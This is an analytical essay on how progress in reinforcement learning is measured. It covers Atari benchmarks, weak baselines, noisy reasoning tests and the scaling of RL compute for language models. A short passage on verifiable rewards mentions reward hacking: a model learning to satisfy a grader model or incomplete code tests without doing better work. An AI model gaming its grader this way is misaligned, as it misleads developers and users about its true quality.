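The choice of human baseline is much less of a problem for growth rates. In any single game, the human score appears only in the denominator, so it cancels out when one agent's normalized score is divided by another's. If an agent doubles its margin over random play, its score doubles under either baseline. This does not always hold for the median across games, because a new baseline can change which game is in the middle. Even against the stricter world-record baseline, the median rose from about 3% for Rainbow-IQN in 2019 to between 25% and 51% for later agents that Fan listed by the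 end of 2021. That is an increase of 8 to 16 times in little more than two years, although differences in test rules or training frames may explain some of it.

### Tuning an old algorithm

In 2019 SimPLe, the first agent on Atari 100k, appeared to show that learning a model of the game made RL far more sample-efficient. Its main comparison was with Rainbow, which SimPLe's developers had tuned only lightly for small amounts of data. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (2019) describes the tuning as a search over two settings on a single game, Pong.

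van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, tried again. They updated Rainbow's network at every step instead of every fourth step, used 20 real rewards in each target instead of 3, and started training after 1,600 steps instead of 20,000. This version, later known as DER, matched SimPLe's median score after 70,000 steps. By 100,000 steps its score was about 25% higher.

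Kielak (2020), in *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency*, argued that SimPLe's advantage came from extra training on each sample. SimPLe's simulated play was equivalent to about 31 updates per step. When Kielak gave Rainbow eight updates per step, it beat SimPLe in half of the 26 games and finished training within a day, while SimPLe took more than three weeks.

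The more than tenfold saving in samples that Dorner attributes to this kind of retuning is real and would be useful to a robotics company, for example. But it required no new learning method, and someone could probably have found it when Rainbow appeared in 2017. A trend that dates the saving to 2019 therefore places too much of the progress in later years.

Dorner notes that neglect of sample efficiency distorts the trend if researchers pay more attention to it over time, and he thinks they arguably have. Neglect that was equally common in every year would not affect the trend. This is the fault most likely to look like acceleration, as in the last column of the first table. It should also be temporary, since researchers can make the easy gains from neglected settings only once.

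Weak baselines also appear outside Atari. Dizon-Paradis, Wormald and colleagues trained 16 algorithms on 23 small tasks in *Resource Usage Evaluation of Discrete Model-Free Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2024). One implementation of DQN beat nearly all the newer algorithms in most categories, often by 20 points or more out of 100. It also beat another implementation of DQN. A new method could therefore look like a major advance or a step backwards depending on which DQN implementation was used as the baseline.

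### Rankings with little data and with much data

Most of the post-2020 evidence on sample efficiency comes from agents trained on two hours of play, while most of the earlier evidence comes from agents trained on 200 million frames. *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms* (Korkmaz, 2026) argues that rankings at one training budget do little to predict rankings at the other.

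The theoretical argument concerns regret, which is the total reward an agent loses compared with perfect play. In a simplified setting, and leaving out constants, the best achievable regret after K games is about

regret ≈ d√K + √d × I × K

Here d is the number of features the agent's model uses, and I is the error that remains however much data it gets. A large model has more to learn, which makes the first term bigger, but it can have a smaller permanent error. For example, a small model might have d = 10 and I = 0.01, and a large one d = 100 and I = 0.0001. After 10,000 games the small model does much better, with a regret of about 1,300 compared with 10,000 for the large one. After 100 million games the large model does better, with a regret of about 1.1 million compared with 3.3 million for the small one.

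Korkmaz's experiments show the same reversal. With 200 million frames, C51 and its successors do better than the 2015 dueling network. But on Atari 100k, the dueling network had a median of 23%, compared with 9% for C51 and 5% for its successor IQN. This undermines a well-known result for DrQ, an agent that adds altered copies of each image to the training data. DrQ's reported gain over DER was 82%, but DrQ is built on the dueling network, and its gain over that network alone was only 11%.

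The experiments also have weaknesses. The dueling network's large lead is in the median score, which is noisy on this benchmark. The dueling network's mean score was 29%, slightly below C51's 31%. Korkmaz also gave every algorithm the settings from the DrQ paper, which DrQ's developers had presumably chosen to suit a dueling network. C51 might have done better with settings chosen for it.

Even so, the basic point is sound, and it limits what we can conclude from a single trend. Atari 100k measures progress at learning from two hours of play, which might be faster or slower than progress with a large training budget. A series that switches from one to the other could show a change of pace that neither has on its own.

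### Small tests for language models

Research on reasoning models has repeated many of these mistakes. The 2024 AIME, a popular test, has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. If a model has an even chance of solving each problem, its score has a standard deviation of 9 points, and two attempts at the test would differ by 10 points or more about half the time. Averaging 16 attempts reduces the standard deviation to about 2 points, but the 30 problems may still happen to suit one model more than another.

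*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) re-evaluated recent reasoning methods under a common procedure. Scores depended on the random seed, prompt wording, sampling settings and hardware. Many of the RL methods gave only modest improvements, far smaller than their developers had reported. These methods also tended to overfit to small tests such as the AIME.

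Weak baselines are a particular concern because they inflate the measured gain from RL, though not necessarily the final score. A pretrained model may solve a problem but write the answer in a format that the checker rejects. RL quickly teaches it the right format, and the higher score can be mistaken for better reasoning.

Noise cannot explain the largest gains. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on this test rose by 62 percentage points during training, or about 19 of the 30 problems. The many claims of an extra three or five points need more evidence. Progress measured from such claims could also falsely appear to accelerate if more and more groups tuned their methods to the same few tests.

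### How the errors compare with the gains

The Atari gains are also too large for these faults to fully explain. BBF's 500-fold improvement in sample efficiency over DQN took 99 months, or 11 months per doubling. If better settings alone could have made DQN ten times as efficient in 2015, a 50-fold improvement would remain, or one doubling every 17.5 months. Kielak found that in some games, such as Pong, an agent with more frequent updates needs only 5% to 10% of the usual data. Even if the full twentyfold reduction applied to every game, sample efficiency would still have doubled every 21 months, about half the reported pace.

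Measurement errors affect estimates of acceleration much more than estimates of total growth, because acceleration depends on the difference between two growth rates. The record median on Atari 100k grew 2.9-fold from SimPLe to SPR and then 2.6-fold from SPR to EfficientZero over an equal period, a slight slowdown. If SPR's true median was 20% lower, the figures become 2.3 and 3.3, an acceleration. If it was 20% higher, they become 3.5 and 2.2, a sharp slowdown. Total growth is 7.6-fold in every case. SPR's published median came from ten runs, and Agarwal and colleagues found that errors of this size are possible even with 100 runs.

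## How language models gain from more reinforcement learning compute

Researchers who train Atari agents track how many samples the agents use, but developers of language models care more about compute, because a model can write as many practice answers as its developer will pay for. The pace of progress therefore depends on how much a model improves when its developer uses two or ten times as much compute for RL, and on whether those gains eventually stop.

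### From a question to an updated model

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe a typical setup. They first give a pretrained model some supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is further next-token training on worked solutions. Then, in RL, the model writes 16 answers to each of 48 maths questions. It picks its tokens partly at random, so the answers differ. A program ignores the working and uses algebra software to compare each final answer with the known one, so that 1/2 and 0.5 count as equal.

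A correct answer scores +1 and a wrong answer scores −1. As in DeepSeek's method, training then makes every token of an answer slightly more likely if the answer scored above average, and slightly less likely if it scored below average.

The checker grades only the final answer, so every step in a correct answer gets credit, including pointless ones. Over millions of answers, this mostly averages out. A helpful step appears more often in correct answers than in wrong ones, so its probability rises, while the probability of a step that makes no difference is pushed up and down about equally.

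Most of the compute goes to generating answers. In a typical run on 80 GPUs, Khatri and colleagues used 64 to generate them and 16 to update the model.

Mathematics and code suit this method because answers are far easier to check than to find, and because there are large collections of problems with known solutions. A program can grade millions of answers consistently. No program can check whether a short story is good, and if a second model scores the stories, the first may learn to write stories that score well without being better. Tests for code can also miss errors, so a model can be rewarded for an incorrect program.

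Early RL runs on language models, such as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, used little compute compared with pretraining. That run took 100,000 GPU-hours, or about 68 seconds of GPU time for each of its 5.3 million answers. Khatri and colleagues put this at 3.75% of the model's pretraining compute, which implies about 2.7 million GPU-hours of pretraining.

RL began as a small addition to pretraining, but *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) estimates that, on balance, it now uses more compute than pretraining. The company Reflection pretrained its model Beam on 6,144 GPUs for under four weeks, then ran RL on about 10,500 GPUs of the same type for four weeks. RL therefore took at least 1.7 times as many GPU-hours as pretraining.

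### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring what this kind of spending buys. Most of their runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on maths problems. They set aside 1,000 problems, and after every 100 training steps they had the model answer each of these 16 times. The average share of correct answers, the pass rate, followed an S-shaped curve:

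R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the pass rate after C GPU-hours of RL, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling, the pass rate the model would approach with unlimited RL compute. C_mid is the midpoint, the number of GPU-hours at which the model has made half its possible gain. B is the steepness. With a higher B, the model moves through the middle of the curve with a smaller increase in compute.

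| Run | Ceiling (A) | Midpoint (C_mid) | Steepness (B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard run, 768 answers per update | 0.610 | 2,542 | 1.92 |
| 2,048 answers per update | 0.645 | 10,909 | 1.70 |
| Longer answers, up to 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 11,272 | 1.89 |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 0.710 | 4,242 | 1.65 |

To work out one point, suppose the model in the standard run starts with a pass rate of 30%. After 8,000 GPU-hours, (2,542 / 8,000)^1.92 is 0.11, so the model has made 1 / 1.11, or 90%, of its possible gain. That gain is 61 − 30 = 31 points, and the pass rate is 30 + 0.90 × 31 = 58%. Repeating the calculation for the first two runs in the table, with the same assumed start, gives these pass rates:

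| GPU-hours | 768 answers per update | 2,048 answers per update |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 52% | 35% |
| 8,000 | 58% | 43% |
| 16,000 | 60% | 53% |
| 50,000 | 61% | 62% |
| 100,000 | 61% | 64% |

A researcher who stopped at 16,000 GPU-hours would choose the smaller batch. It is the worse choice for anyone who can afford 50,000.

The gain from each doubling of RL compute can grow for a while even if the training method stays the same. With 2,048 answers per update, going from 4,000 to 8,000 GPU-hours adds 7.5 points, and the next doubling adds almost 10. Anyone who saw only this part of the curve would report rising returns to compute, but the final doubling, from 50,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours, adds less than 2 points. If a developer doubled its RL compute at regular intervals, the model's score would appear to accelerate at first and then flatten.

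### Which choices raised the ceiling

Extra compute can't take a run above its ceiling, so the most valuable improvements raise that ceiling. One of the largest improvements in the study came from fixing a rounding problem. The GPUs that generate answers and the GPUs that update the model run different software, so they calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. RL is very sensitive to this mismatch. When Khatri and colleagues used more precise 32-bit numbers in the model's last layer, the fitted ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61.

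The update rule also mattered. The model has usually changed between writing an answer and training on it, so the rule compares each token's new probability with its old one. Under DeepSeek's rule, GRPO, and a popular refinement called DAPO, the model can stop learning from a token if its probability has moved too far. CISPO, from the Chinese company MiniMax, limits such a token's influence but still lets the model learn from it. In the first round of tests, CISPO's ceiling was much higher than DAPO's.

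Longer answers, larger batches and a larger model also raised the ceiling. The larger model, Llama 4 Scout, passed the 8-billion-parameter model's final result with a sixth of the RL compute the smaller model used.

Other choices mainly changed how quickly the model reached its ceiling. In a basic system, GPUs that finish their answers early sit idle until the longest answer is done. PipelineRL gives them new questions right away and updates the model partway through an answer. Interconnects' *How to scale RL* (2025) reports that this combination produces answers more than four times as fast as standard systems. Different ways of scaling the rewards made little difference.

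It is not always clear whether a change raises the ceiling or speeds up learning. Khatri and colleagues combined the best settings into a recipe called ScaleRL, then undid one choice at a time and trained for 16,000 GPU-hours. Almost every version reached a similar ceiling, within the margin of error of 0.02. Going back from CISPO to DAPO mostly slowed learning, with the steepness falling from 2.01 to 1.77. The rounding fix made little difference to the smaller model in these tests, but they kept it because it still helped Scout. As with the parts of Rainbow, each component's effect depended on what else was in the system, so adding up the gains reported in separate papers would exaggerate total progress.

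The ranking of algorithms can also reverse as compute budgets grow. *To Critic or Not to Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compared GRPO with PPO, an older algorithm that trains a second network, the critic, to predict rewards. Across more than 1,200 runs, PPO generally did better with small batches, and training its critic was worthwhile when compute was scarce. With large budgets, GRPO could match PPO using less training compute. An academic group and a large company may therefore need different methods, and results from one don't show how fast the other is improving.

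### How well short runs predicted long ones

Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the largest run and used it to predict the next 50,000, and the results closely matched. Extrapolation also worked for Scout, from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours, and for the smaller experiments, from 8,000 to 16,000. Three repeats of the same run gave ceilings within 0.015 of one another.

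The forecast depended on the choice of formula. A power law, the usual curve for pretraining, predicted that the 100,000-hour run would eventually solve every problem, but its predicted ceiling fell to 0.74 when the researchers left out more of the early data. The S-shaped curve predicted a ceiling of 0.645 both times, and the run leveled off near 0.65.

But these predictions reach only two or three times beyond the data, and they depend on stable training. With DeepSeek's recipe, the run broke down after about 6,000 GPU-hours as more and more answers were cut off at the length limit, and no fit to the earlier data would have predicted that.

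The ceiling also applies to one model and one set of problems. Interconnects points out that the study did not test different training data or look for the best base model, and describes the curves as more useful for comparing recipes than as a basic law of how models improve. A developer who reaches a ceiling can switch to a better model or harder problems and start on a new curve. Progress across the industry could therefore stay fast while each run flattens, as long as developers keep finding better models or harder problems.

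### What reasoning training was worth in pretraining compute

Another way to measure the benefit of RL is to estimate how much extra pretraining would have had the same effect. Epoch AI calls this the compute-equivalent gain. Its researchers fitted a curve that predicts test scores from pretraining compute for a family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series. They then found how much pretraining compute would match a reasoning model's score, and divided that by the compute used to train the ordinary model that the reasoning model was probably built from.

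On GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions, OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, scored as well as GPT-4o would have with about 9 times the training compute. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet compared with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, estimates of the equivalent increase in training compute range from 1x to 100x, with 10x in the middle. The reasoning models probably took less than 20% more compute to train than the ordinary ones, so the gain was large for the compute added.

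RL accounts for only part of the gain. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with or without long reasoning, and writes 10 to 20 times as many tokens with it. By comparing the two modes, Epoch AI attributed about half of the gain to training and half to the longer reasoning. Since these gains multiply, an even split of 10x means about 3.2x from each. The estimates also rest on guesses about which ordinary model each reasoning model came from. Epoch AI calls the estimates highly uncertain, but considers them fairly strong evidence of a very large improvement on at least some tests.

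The improvement was broad but uneven. About 10% of the benchmarks that Epoch AI checked showed essentially no gain, while scores on most of the others rose by more than 5 percentage points. Reasoning models did hardly any better at creative writing or at guessing where a photo was taken. Benchmarks probably exaggerate the typical benefit, because people tend to build them from questions with easily checked answers, the kind that RL trains on.

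RL on one subject may not help much with others. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found that RL on mathematics improved results on easier and harder maths tasks but had a negligible effect on other subjects. Commercial models may have improved broadly partly because they were trained on many kinds of task. If so, developers have to build new training problems for each new skill, and the supply of good problems could limit the pace of improvement as much as compute does.

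### How pretraining changes the return on RL

Shen, Li and colleagues measured both stages together in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (July 2026). They used chess because doing this with large language models would have been far too expensive. They pretrained models with between 5 million and 1 billion parameters on human games from the website Lichess, teaching them to predict the next move as a language model predicts the next word. SFT then taught the models to write out possible continuations before choosing a move. In the RL stage, the models attempted chess puzzles and earned a reward only if every move was correct.

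After 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, the researchers arrived at a joint scaling law:

pass rate = f(pretraining loss) + g(parameters, pretraining tokens) × (log₁₀ RL compute − log₁₀ reference compute)

The first term is the pass rate at a chosen reference amount of RL compute, and it rises as pretraining loss falls. The second term adjusts the pass rate for RL compute above or below that amount. The function g is the slope, or the number of points gained each time RL compute grows tenfold. It is higher for models that have seen more pretraining data and slightly higher for larger models.

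Suppose model X would score 40% at the reference compute, with a slope of 8 points per tenfold increase in RL compute. Model Y, with more pretraining, would score 50%, with a slope of 10. At a hundredth of the reference compute, X would score 40 − 2 × 8 = 24% and Y would score 50 − 2 × 10 = 30%. Pretraining gave Y both a higher score at low compute and a steeper slope, so its lead grows from 6 points to 10 as RL compute rises to the reference level.

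The rank correlation between pretraining loss and performance after RL was 0.93 at the lowest reference compute and 0.99 at the highest. This gives some experimental support to Pachocki's view that RL mostly harnesses what pretraining has created.

The law describes the part of the S-shaped curve before it flattens, where every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. A developer whose model and methods stay the same would have to multiply its RL compute by the same factor every year to make a steady yearly gain. Shen and colleagues found that the pattern no longer held on easy puzzles once the stronger models could solve most of them.

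Shen and colleagues also looked for the best way to divide a compute budget between pretraining and RL. A small budget should go almost entirely to pretraining, since RL achieves little with a weak model. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. Under their fitted law, the best share was about 20% for 50 million parameters and 28% for 680 million. Beam's developer devoted at least 63% of its GPU-hours to RL, but the figures aren't directly comparable, because Shen and colleagues counted arithmetic operations, and GPUs perform fewer of those per hour when they generate text one token at a time, as they do in RL.

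Chess moves are much simpler than language, so the researchers repeated part of the experiment with a 1-billion-parameter language model and maths problems. They saved 14 versions of the model at points between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens of pretraining, then gave each the same SFT and RL. Versions with more pretraining again improved faster during RL and scored higher after it. The pattern isn't limited to chess, although nobody has published a similar test on a model near the size of the leading ones.

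### Whether RL adds abilities

If RL only brings out what a pretrained model can already do, its gains must end when there is nothing left to bring out. Yue and colleagues made this case in 2025, using a test called pass@k, which gives a model k attempts at each question and counts the question as solved if any attempt is correct. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, then:

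pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Yue and colleagues found that models trained with RL scored higher than the original models with one attempt per question, but that the original models caught up or overtook them when both had many attempts. For example, on a test with two questions, the original model might solve the first in 50% of attempts and the second in 10%. If RL makes the model always solve the first and never the second, its average score on one attempt rises from 30% to 50%. With many attempts, though, the original model will probably solve both questions, while the trained model will still solve only one.

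| | Chance of solving question 1 | Chance of solving question 2 | pass@1 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 30% | 5% | 17.5% | 98% |
| After RL | 90% | 1% | 45.5% | 74% |

RL has made the model much more useful to someone who wants one answer, but worse at question 2, which the original model would almost certainly have solved within 64 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL mostly makes a model more likely to use lines of reasoning it already favoured.

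One weakness of the test is that a model can sometimes guess the answer. Every answer on the AIME is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,000 times would have a 63% chance of getting a given problem right at least once. A high pass@k on such a test therefore doesn't prove that the original model could reason its way to the solution.

Other researchers argued that Yue and colleagues had studied RL runs that were too short or too narrow. The ProRL project trained a small, 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours on a mix of reasoning tasks. According to Khatri and colleagues, the training produced solution strategies that the original model lacked. Yuan and colleagues argued that RL can combine skills from pretraining into new ones. Sun and colleagues saw sudden breakthroughs on some problems and complete failure on others.

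Shen and colleagues' chess experiments help explain why the results conflict. The researchers could list every legal move and calculate how likely the model was to play it before and after RL. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On harder ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves, which offset some of these gains. This is why pass@1 rose steadily while pass@16 stayed nearly flat for the larger models and in some cases fell slightly. More pretraining often improved pass@16 more than the same amount of compute used for RL.

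They also tested directly whether RL only sharpens the model's existing probabilities. If it did, the new probabilities would equal the old ones raised to a single power and rescaled. That formula fitted only moderately well, and the best-fitting power varied a great deal from one position to another.

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* used artificial problems built from known basic operations, so the researchers could control what the model had learned before RL. According to *Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL Interplay*, a summary of the study, RL raised pass@128 only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the RL problems were at the edge of what the model could do. Short runs on problems that are too easy or too hard would therefore show only sharpening.

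The evidence now suggests that RL mostly makes rare successes common, but that with suitable problems it can also bring a model to solutions it would almost never have reached before. Whether that counts as a new ability depends partly on the definition, since even a 1% chance of success is not zero. Comparing models before and after RL is also getting harder. Lambert doubts that "true" base models, with little ability to reason step by step, still exist, because developers now mix written reasoning into earlier stages of training.

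RL needs a model to solve a problem at least some of the time before it can improve the model on that problem, and this matters most for the pace of progress. Each improvement in pretraining can let the model occasionally solve new problems, and RL can then make it reliable at them. If this is right, gains from RL could continue for a long time, but they would depend on progress outside RL.

### Why RL worked better than expected

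The success of RL surprised many people in the field, because in theory a model learns very little from each answer. In pretraining, a model gets feedback on every token. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* puts this at about 3 bits of information per token for most of pretraining. In RL, the only feedback is whether the whole answer was right, which is at most 1 bit. For an answer of 10,000 tokens, that is 30,000 times less information per token. An essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site adds that the feedback usually carries less than 1 bit. If a model succeeds 1% of the time, nearly every result is a predictable failure, and the average information per answer is only 0.08 bits.

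In September 2026 the podcast's host discussed this puzzle with John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and now chief scientist at Thinking Machines; Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of Zyphra; and Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at Baseten (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*).

Millidge gave two reasons, according to Zhang's *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, a Chinese report on the conversation. The first is mid-training, a stage between pretraining and RL in which developers train the model on large amounts of synthetic reasoning. Millidge thinks this takes the model about 80% of the way to its final state, leaving RL to refine it. The second is that the few bits RL provides are all about whether the answer is correct, whereas most of the information in next-token training is about details that don't affect correctness.

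Millidge (2026) developed the second argument two months earlier in an essay, *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, and labelled it speculative. In practice, RL works better than collecting a model's own correct answers and training it to predict every token in them, even though that method supplies more information. This suggests that the amount of information is not decisive. RL can also produce strong gains in as few as ten steps.

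That comparison only partly supports Millidge. RL also adjusts every token of an answer, including irrelevant ones, but it filters those out by comparing right answers with wrong ones, which training on correct answers alone doesn't do. So RL may do better because it learns from failures as well as because its goal is better targeted.

Millidge's account explains why RL on language models looks so different from RL on Atari. DQN had to learn everything from the little information in its rewards, whereas pretraining has already given a language model most of what it needs, so a few bits of the right information can change its behaviour a great deal. On this view, RL's apparent gain in efficiency since Atari came largely from pretraining, and RL could never teach a model a language from scratch with so little information.

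O'Neill compared RL to a phase change, like water freezing. On a single task, a model's pass rate may jump from 0.5% to 90% over a short stretch of training. Different tasks jump at different times, so the average pass rate over dozens of tasks rises smoothly. If a few tasks jump early, most in the middle and a few late, the average could follow the S-shaped curve that Khatri and colleagues measured. O'Neill also thinks that models that learn to handle longer tasks can apply some of that skill to other tasks.

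Schulman spoke more about the drawbacks of RL. Models trained with it keep returning to the same story themes and character names, a loss of variety that resembles the flat pass@16 scores in chess. Earlier in the conversation, he said that the most important advances often come from generalisation that nobody had reason to expect. One of his examples was that training on tasks with checkable answers also helps with tasks that are harder to check.

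If mid-training accounts for most of the gains, further gains will depend on better synthetic data, and much of the apparent progress in RL is progress in preparing models for it. If the kind of generalisation Schulman describes continues, RL on mathematics and code could speed up progress in subjects where no program can check the answer. The 2025 scaling study found negligible transfer from maths, which is evidence against this, but its training runs were much smaller and covered a single subject.

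## Whether the recent gains come from a one-time increase in compute

Language models improved quickly from late 2024, while their developers were rapidly increasing the compute they used for RL. Developers started with so little RL compute that the first tenfold increases cost almost nothing, but later ones would multiply a company's whole training budget. If extra RL compute caused most of the gains, progress should slow once RL takes up a large part of that budget.

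### The forecast that RL compute would run out of room

Josh You made this case in May 2025, in Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?*. OpenAI had released o3 four months after o1 and reported a tenfold increase in training compute between them. He argued that this figure almost certainly covers only RL. OpenAI's chart of the two training runs starts at 10,000 times less compute than the final o3, and the model at that point already scored 25% on the AIME. A model trained with so little compute in total could hardly have scored that high.

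A tenfold increase every four months is a thousandfold increase a year. Compute for the largest training runs, counting every stage, was growing about fourfold a year. Epoch AI had estimated that RL for DeepSeek-R1 took 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, while the largest runs took more than 10²⁶ in total. On a logarithmic scale, RL compute was rising by 3 tenfold steps a year and total compute by 0.6, so the gap would close in about 11 months:

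time to close = log₁₀(10²⁶ / (6 × 10²³)) / (3 − 0.6) = 2.2 / 2.4 = 0.93 years

RL compute would catch up with total compute in 8 months if it grew tenfold every three months, or in 15 months if it grew tenfold every five. Josh You expected them to converge by 2026 if the leading RL runs were near R1's size. After that, RL compute could grow no faster than total compute.

The starting point is uncertain. Epoch AI put R1's RL at about 20% of its pretraining compute, while Khatri and colleagues put the R1-Zero run at 3.75%. But starting from a figure five times lower would delay convergence by less than four months.

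Some developers had spent far less. RL for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra took under 1% of the compute used to pretrain its original base model, and RL for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning took under 0.01%. Both models got impressive test scores, though they had first trained on worked answers from other reasoning models. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that spending $1 million on RL instead of $0.1 million was enough for huge gains, and that companies were working to raise this to hundreds of millions and billions. Going from $1 million to $1 billion requires three tenfold increases, which would take one year at the pace from o1 to o3.

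Josh You did not think reasoning models were near their peak, and he thought the next few increases in compute could bring dramatic gains. He warned that a shortage of suitable problems could also hold RL back. He acknowledged that better data and algorithms might have caused most of the progress so far, in which case progress could stay fast after compute growth slowed.

### Ord's argument from OpenAI's charts

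In October 2025 the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, tried to estimate how much each tenfold increase in compute improves performance. He started from a two-panel chart that OpenAI published with o1. One panel plots accuracy on the AIME against the compute used for RL training, and the other plots it against the compute the model uses to answer. Both horizontal axes are logarithmic and span a factor of about 100. OpenAI left the numbers off these axes, but a later version of the chart has relative values that confirm the range. Ord reproduces that version in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, from November 2025.

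Over that range, more inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, or 30 points per tenfold increase. More RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%, or 16 to 17 points per tenfold increase. Ord treats the RL slope as half the inference slope. On that basis, going from 20% to 80% takes 10,000 times as much RL compute, compared with 100 times as much inference compute.

The chart from the o3 launch extends the RL line. It covers three tenfold increases in training compute for o1 and one more for o3. Over those four increases, accuracy rises from about 26% to 88%, an average of about 15.5 points each.

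Ord also checked the ratio against token counts. If a tenfold increase in RL compute improves scores as much as a √10-fold (about 3.2-fold) increase in inference compute, it should cut the tokens needed for a given score by the same factor. In OpenAI's charts, o1 needs about three times as many tokens as o3 to reach the same score, and o3 needs about three times as many as GPT-5 on science and software tests. The second gap would fit another tenfold increase in RL compute, but Ord had no figure for how much GPT-5 used, so that comparison can't confirm the ratio.

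The argument's largest number, a 1,000,000-fold increase in RL compute to match one new GPT generation, comes from a comparison with pretraining. Each model from GPT-2 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before. Two earlier estimates, one from experiments with board games, suggest that matching a 100-fold increase in training compute takes about a 1,000-fold increase in inference compute, or three tenfold steps. RL needs twice as many tenfold steps as inference, so it would need six, or 1,000,000 times more compute.

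Early RL scaling still improved scores with little extra compute, because RL used so little to begin with. In Ord's example, o1's RL used 1% as much compute as its pretraining and o3's used 10%, so total training compute rose only from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining compute. The table continues the example. If Ord's slope holds, the score rises by about 15 points with each row until the curve flattens.

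| RL compute (pretraining = 1) | Total training compute | Increase in the total from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

In July 2025 xAI showed a chart suggesting that it had trained Grok 4 with about as much compute for RL as for pretraining, as in the third row. Ord estimates that by late 2025 the industry had increased RL compute about a millionfold while at most doubling total training compute. Another millionfold increase in RL compute would multiply the total by about 500,000, which he rounds up to a million. xAI trained Grok 4 on 200,000 GPUs in one data centre, so by his rounded figure it would need a million data centres of that size.

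Ord did not expect gains from RL to stop at once. In October he thought ten times more compute might bring another jump in reasoning, and in November he thought "another jump or two" was possible with 10 or 100 times more. After that, he expected companies to depend on inference compute. They pay for training once, but pay for longer answers every time someone uses the model. In his example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, RL gave a modest boost at a fixed answer length, and most of the gain came from answers about 30 times as long.

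### How far the charts support the estimate

The claim that RL has half the slope of inference holds up fairly well in both percentage points and the odds of a correct answer. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raises accuracy from 20% to 80%, which multiplies the odds by 16, or by 4 for each tenfold increase. A hundredfold increase in RL compute raises accuracy from 33% to 66%, which multiplies the odds by 3.9, or by about 2 for each tenfold increase. RL therefore needs about twice as many tenfold increases to improve the odds by the same factor. Going from 20% to 80% takes between about 4,000 and 11,000 times as much RL compute, depending on the unit and the choice between OpenAI's two RL charts.

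Ord's conclusions from this ratio are much less certain. All the RL curves come from one company and one mathematics competition, and he had to read the slopes off a small number of points. The curves also describe early training methods. If each tenfold increase in RL compute adds s points, a 60-point rise takes 10^(60/s) times the compute, so a small error in the slope s becomes a very large error in the compute estimate.

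| Points per tenfold increase in RL | Compute to go from 20% to 80% | Compute for a GPT-sized jump |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10,000 times | 1,000,000 times |
| 20 | 1,000 times | about 30,000 times |
| 30 | 100 times | 1,000 times |

The last column uses Ord's assumption that a GPT-sized jump improves performance as much as three tenfold increases in inference compute, or 90 points at 30 points each. A 90-point gain would span almost the whole range of a test scored from 0 to 100, so a test like the AIME could not show whether RL had produced one. The assumption also comes from board games and may not hold for language models.

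Ord links the shallow slope to the small amount of information RL gets from each answer. But if RL were 10,000 times less efficient than pretraining at every stage, the whole curve would shift to the right on a logarithmic axis without changing slope. A shallower slope requires RL to become less efficient as training goes on.

Longer answers could have this effect. Suppose the average answer grows in proportion to the number of training steps, as it roughly did for most of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's run. Total compute then grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times the compute allows only 10 times as many steps. If the score depends on the logarithm of the number of steps, its slope against the logarithm of compute is half what it would be if answers stayed the same length. A developer could then gain more from the same compute by limiting answer length, so the slope is less likely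 to be a fixed property of RL.

### Better methods and cheaper answers

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a February reply to Ord, accepts that more inference is often the cheaper way to solve a task a model can already do. Its main objection to the 10,000-fold figure is that RL methods have improved. In the scaling study by Khatri and colleagues, the ScaleRL recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO on comparable tests. If OpenAI's methods improved as much, the last row of the table above would apply, and the 10,000-fold figure would fall to 100-fold.

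That comparison used much less compute than o1 or o3. A steeper curve can also reach the same ceiling sooner, so doubling the slope doesn't necessarily double the total gain. Still, OpenAI had little reason to use RL compute efficiently while RL was a tiny part of the budget, and companies have since built larger and more varied sets of training tasks. It would be surprising if the slope had not improved at all.

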